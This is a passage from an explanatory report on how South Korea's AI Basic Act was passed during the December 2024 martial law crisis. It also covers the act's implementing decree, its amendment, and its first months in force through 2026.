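Lee won the presidency in June 2025, so his government completed the rules. His science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had asked for a minimal set of standards at the Assembly's 2024 hearing, when he worked for LG.

The ministry missed its own June 2025 deadline for a draft decree and published one on 8 September. Formal public consultation began on 12 November. On 21 December the National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, asked for substantial changes. *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*, a joint statement by Korean civil society groups, lists them. The commission wanted duties to protect affected persons such as job applicants, and a clearer list of high-impact uses that would include emotion recognition at work and school. It also wanted companies to keep records for ten years instead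 of five.

Another recommendation was to lower the threshold for large models to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because no model in South Korea had reached 10<sup>26</sup>. Lee's government chose the more lenient rule on at least two points, keeping the higher threshold and the five-year period in the final decree.

The act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for investigations, corrective orders and fines. During that time the ministry investigates only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. Companies still have to comply, as Lee Geun-woo stresses, but those that don't are unlikely to face any penalty before 2027. According to Seungmin Helen Lee, at least one lawmaker proposed postponing the act until January 2029.

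### The December 2025 amendment

The Assembly first amended the act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect. The amendment merged nine bills with support from both parties, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*. Public institutions must now give priority to AI products when they buy goods and services, and the amendment provides a legal basis for exempting them from liability for resulting damage. It also allows the government to help people who cannot afford AI services and requires it to consult disabled and elderly people on AI policy. Some of these provisions took effect in January 2026 and the rest on 21 July.

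*South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the amendment left the disputed rules and penalties unchanged. The amendment did fit Lee's earlier calls for public investment in AI and free access to it for all citizens.

### The first months in force

Companies had trouble working out what the act required. By late September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions, according to Cho Byeo-ri's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). Of these, 212 were about notices and labels, and 117 about whether a system was high-impact. Companies could use an invisible watermark, for example, only if they also told people at least once, in text or speech, that AI had made the content.

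Lawmakers proposed both stricter and looser rules. Ahn Se-jun's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026) counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party wanted companies to set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party wanted to classify AI that assigns and manages workers as high-impact.

Two sponsors of the 2024 bills that had included "permit first, regulate later" were also among them. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party now wanted the state to designate and control AI models that could threaten national security or public safety. Kim Woo-young, a Democrat, proposed dropping the label where AI had only helped with simple edits such as color correction. As in 2024, party affiliation was a poor predictor of how strict a lawmaker's bill would be.

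In October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, asked the ministry for 19 changes. The Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) reports that the federation wanted the act to treat internal AI differently from services for customers unless the AI was high-impact, so the duties on an employer's own hiring software would remain. The federation also wanted developers to be legally required to give safety information to the companies that use their AI, because the act only requires them to make an effort to do so. It also complained that the ministry had still not finalized two sets of detailed rules, on high-impact AI and on the safety of large models, after publishing drafts in March and July.

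The government says it will clarify the rules without slowing AI development. In September, Bae argued that a country trying to catch up should not slow down but needs working "brakes" for the risks, according to Park Jong-jin's *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'* (2026). Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026) reports that the ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and aims to publish them in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest. The grace period could also end that January, so companies may face their first fines before the ministry publishes the new guidelines.

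## How did the act win 260 votes during the martial law crisis?

The parties had settled the text before the crisis began. When Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, the science committee had already approved the merged bill unanimously, and only the judiciary committee's review and the final vote remained. The crisis threatened to delay the act, but hardly anyone used it to reopen debate on its contents.

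| Date | Political crisis | AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | | The science committee approves the merged text |
| 3–4 December | Yoon declares martial law at 10:27 p.m., the Assembly votes against it, and he lifts it at about 4:30 a.m. | |
| 7 December | The first attempt to impeach Yoon fails | |
| 11 December | | The science minister asks for quick passage |
| 14 December | The Assembly impeaches Yoon, and Prime Minister Han Duck-soo becomes acting president | |
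| 17 December | | The judiciary committee approves the bill |
| 24 December | | The parties include it in a list of more than 110 agreed bills |
| 26 December | Han refuses to appoint three Constitutional Court justices unless the parties agree | The full Assembly passes it |
| 27 December | The Assembly impeaches Han, and Choi Sang-mok becomes acting president | |
| 10 January 2025 | | The bill reaches the government |
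| 15 January | Investigators arrest Yoon | |
| 21 January | | The government promulgates the act |

### What Lee did in December

Lee at first thought the martial law broadcast was fake. He told CNN on 5 December that he had been in bed at home when his wife showed him a YouTube video of Yoon's announcement, according to Watson, Wright and colleagues in *South Korean opposition leader thought martial law announcement was ‘a deepfake’*. Seungmin Helen Lee (2025) writes in *South Korea’s Evolving AI Regulations* that the head of the Bank of Korea and officials in Yoon's own office had similar reactions.

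There is no record of Lee Jae-myung connecting his own confusion that night with the AI bill. The act's labels for realistic fakes would not have helped him, because the video was genuine and a missing label doesn't prove that a video is real. Seungmin Helen Lee points out that the act does not directly address political or sexual deepfakes, and expects it to do little to reduce public doubt about genuine footage.

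Lawmakers forced their way past soldiers into the Assembly and voted to end martial law. At about 1:30 a.m., Lee told reporters outside the chamber that the declaration was void because Yoon had not met the constitutional conditions and had skipped the required cabinet decision. He told soldiers and police to return to their posts and warned that anyone who obeyed an illegal order would be an accomplice. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung: "Crisis is an Opportunity"* reports that he also called the night a turning point for a return to "a normal society".

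For the next ten days Lee concentrated on removing Yoon. On 6 December he told foreign news agencies that the mental state of a president who could declare martial law was more dangerous than the declaration itself, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung to Foreign Media*. The first impeachment motion failed the next day because all but three of the People Power Party's lawmakers boycotted the vote.

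On 8 December Prime Minister Han Duck-soo and Han Dong-hoon, still the People Power Party's leader, announced that they would manage state affairs together until Yoon left office early. Three months before, Lee and Han Dong-hoon had jointly promised to support the AI industry. According to The Korea Times' *DPK leader accuses ruling party, PM of 'destroying constitutional order'*, Lee now accused both men of "destroying the constitutional order" and called their plan a "second rebellion". His party threatened to bring a new motion to impeach Yoon every week. The National Assembly passed the second motion on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than it needed.

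Science Minister Yoo Sang-im, a member of Yoon's cabinet, was the main public advocate for the AI bill in these weeks. The Asia Business Daily's *Minister of Science and Technology Yusangim* reported on 11 December that the crisis had made enactment within the year uncertain. Yoo told reporters that the country needed the bill quickly and that it should be final soon after it passed the judiciary committee.

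### The judiciary committee session of 17 December

The committee took up the bill three days after the Assembly impeached Yoon. Its members agreed that the act should pass quickly, but the Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* describes disputes over military AI, the science ministry's powers and copyright.

Kim Yong-min, a Democrat, questioned Article 4, which exempts AI for defense or national security from the act and leaves the scope of the exemption to a presidential decree. He argued that this amounted to "broadly excluding everything". He said someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during "the recent insurrection", and asked whether the exemption could cover such use and whether the government had considered other safeguards. The minister answered that the bill should go ahead as a basic law and defense could have its own legislation if necessary. When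 Kim suggested classing defense AI as high-impact AI, the minister repeated that later bills should deal with particular fields.

Kim's concern was reasonable, although the exemption is narrower than his question implied. It removes duties the act would otherwise impose, such as managing risks and providing human oversight, but it doesn't authorize anyone to track lawmakers or change other surveillance laws. It also covers only AI used solely for defense or security, so a commercial system that the army also used might not qualify. In the newspaper's account, Kim didn't say that AI had done the tracking.

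His stronger point was that a government that wanted to misuse the exemption could also write the decree that defined it. Two weeks earlier, Yoon had sent soldiers to the Assembly. The committee still left Article 4 unchanged. In his article for APC, Oh Byoung-il called the exemption a "toxic clause" that the Assembly had newly added. Because Yoon was removed from office, Lee's government became responsible for the decree.

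Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to Article 40, which lets the science ministry investigate when it suspects a violation or receives a complaint. He said the merged bill contained an investigative power that was not in the original text, and that this was not a desirable way to legislate. He objected on procedural grounds, but without the article the ministry could have fined companies only for failing to notify users or to appoint an agent in South Korea. The newspaper reports no answer from the minister. Article 40 stayed in the act, but Lee's government later suspended most investigations for the grace period.

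Jeong Hyang-mi, the head of the culture ministry's copyright bureau, made a late request on behalf of creators for a new paragraph requiring companies to disclose a list of the data used to train generative AI. This was a modest version of an idea that the science committee had already dropped from Democrat Kim Woo-young's bill.

Another Democrat, Kim Hyun, called the request "unacceptable" and said it was unnecessary because the act already defers to special provisions in other laws. But that helps a writer or musician only if one of those laws requires disclosure, and the culture ministry was asking for a new requirement.

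The science minister was annoyed and unconvinced. He said that Han, by then acting president, had settled the matter between the ministries that morning, and that the director seemed to have bypassed her superiors. The committee did not add the paragraph. On this point, a Democrat sided with Yoon's science minister against stricter rules. Both were defending a settlement by Han, whom the Democrats impeached ten days later.

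### The vote of 26 December

By then the parties were fighting over the Constitutional Court, which had to decide whether to remove Yoon permanently. The court was three justices short, and Han said on 26 December that he would not appoint the Assembly's three choices until the two parties agreed on them. The Democrats moved to impeach him as well.

The AI bill came up in the Assembly that afternoon. Asia Economy reported that of the 264 members present, 260 voted for the bill, 1 voted against it and 3 abstained. The newspaper gives no names, so its report doesn't show which four members didn't vote for the bill, whether Lee was there or how he voted.

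Seat numbers limit how the 260 votes could have been split between the parties. The Democrats had won 175 seats in April, but four members of their satellite party had since joined smaller parties, and Woo Won-shik had left the party to become Speaker, as Speakers do. That left the Democrats with 170 seats. The People Power Party had 108, and everyone else had 22.

Of the Assembly's 300 members, 36 were absent and 4 were present but did not vote yes. If all 40 were Democrats, then 130 Democrats, or 76 percent, voted for the act, the lowest possible number. If all 40 belonged to the People Power Party instead, its minimum was 68 members, or 63 percent. Both minimums cannot be true at once, because each assumes that all 40 came from a single party.

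Going by these proportions, Lee probably voted yes, but this is only a guess based on how his colleagues voted. Even if all 108 People Power Party members voted for the act, the other 152 yes votes were more than the 133 needed to pass it. The act therefore did not need the governing party's support, though most of the party's members voted for it.

Lee has a much clearer connection to another law passed that day, the repeal of the handset subsidy law, which he had publicly called for. The subsidy law had restricted competition between phone companies since 2014. Shin & Kim explain that the repeal ended carriers' duty to publish their subsidies and the cap on what shops could add, which was 15 percent of the published amount. Customers kept the option of a 25 percent discount on their phone plans. The science ministry announced the repeal and the AI Basic Act together, along with a new law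 on digital inclusion.

The Assembly also limited the government's AI digital textbook project. It reclassified the textbooks as "educational materials", so schools no longer had to adopt them and principals could decide whether to do so. The Assembly evidently supported a general AI law without supporting every use of AI.

### From the vote to promulgation

The National Assembly impeached Han, the acting president, on 27 December, the day after it passed the act, so he never signed it. The 192 members who voted to impeach him did so partly because he had refused to promulgate bills for special investigations of Yoon and his wife. Impeaching a president takes 200 votes, but the Speaker ruled that Han was still a prime minister, for whom 151 were enough. The other 108 members did not vote. Nearly all of them belonged to the People Power Party, at least 68 of whose members had voted with the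 Democrats for the AI act the day before.

Choi Sang-mok, the deputy prime minister, had taken over as acting president when the bill reached him on 10 January 2025. Kyoungsic Min, the privacy lawyer whom Andrews interviewed, saw no reason for a veto because all parties supported the act. Min also argued that vetoes are unusual, though this was a weaker argument so soon after the dispute over Han's refusals. A veto would have achieved little anyway, because the Assembly needed 176 of 264 votes to override it and the bill had just won 260.

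The government promulgated the law on 21 January as Act No. 20676, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute. The bill left its committee under Yoon, passed the Assembly under Han, and became law under Choi.

### Why almost everyone voted yes

The parties' agreement before the crisis explains most of the result. Their policy chiefs agreed on 13 November to move the bill forward. On 22 November the Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* described it as increasingly likely to pass within the year, and it did. Accounts of December show no sign that martial law created the consensus, such as a late concession or a party changing its position.

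The Assembly was also used to passing uncontested bills during its larger fights. In September it had passed 83 of them while the parties were deadlocked over other bills. The AI act's 260 votes are therefore less remarkable than their timing during the crisis suggests. Agreement between the parties did not determine exactly when a bill came to a vote, though. Bills on deposit insurance and moneylending had been less disputed than the AI bill in November, but they did not come to a vote on 26 December.

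Both parties had written bills to promote the AI industry, and this shared support helps explain why they could agree. Yoo (2024), in *South Korea AI law passes parliament, seen taking effect by early 2026*, summarizes government policy as putting innovation first and avoiding restrictive rules. Oh is harsher and writes that both sides "unanimously advocated for the interests of AI technology companies".

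Support for the industry alone doesn't explain the vote, because lawmakers had also supported it in the previous Assembly, where the earlier bill stalled for 15 months. The most likely difference is the removal of "permit first, regulate later", the clause that had most angered civil society groups. It probably also helped that the policy chiefs negotiated the bill as part of a larger package this time.

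No one in the Assembly organized against the bill. Oh says that no lawmakers fought to protect people's safety and rights from AI. This is a little unfair to Kim Yong-min, who raised the issue of surveillance on 17 December, and to Kim Nam-geun, who had presented the civil society groups' bill two weeks earlier. But neither of them delayed the act. The smaller parties had too few members to stop it, and Lee Hae-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party had sponsored one of the 19 bills.

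Lawmakers may also have wanted to show the country that the Assembly still worked, but this is harder to tell. The motive is plausible because the vote came three weeks after soldiers had tried to keep them out of the building, and Oh recalls that the act passed under the banner of "cooperation for people's livelihood". But the parties had set up their council on livelihood bills in October, so this kind of cooperation predated the crisis. No lawmaker is on record giving this reason for a yes vote. At most, this motive may have encouraged the parties to finish the bill in December rather than let it slip into 2025.

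The act was also easy to vote for because it postponed many hard decisions. The science minister answered Kim Yong-min's questions by pointing to future laws. The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* reports that after the vote he promised to write the detailed rules quickly. Lawmakers who wanted stricter rules and those who wanted looser ones could both vote yes and hope to win the argument later. By the summer of 2026, lawmakers on both sides were proposing amendments.
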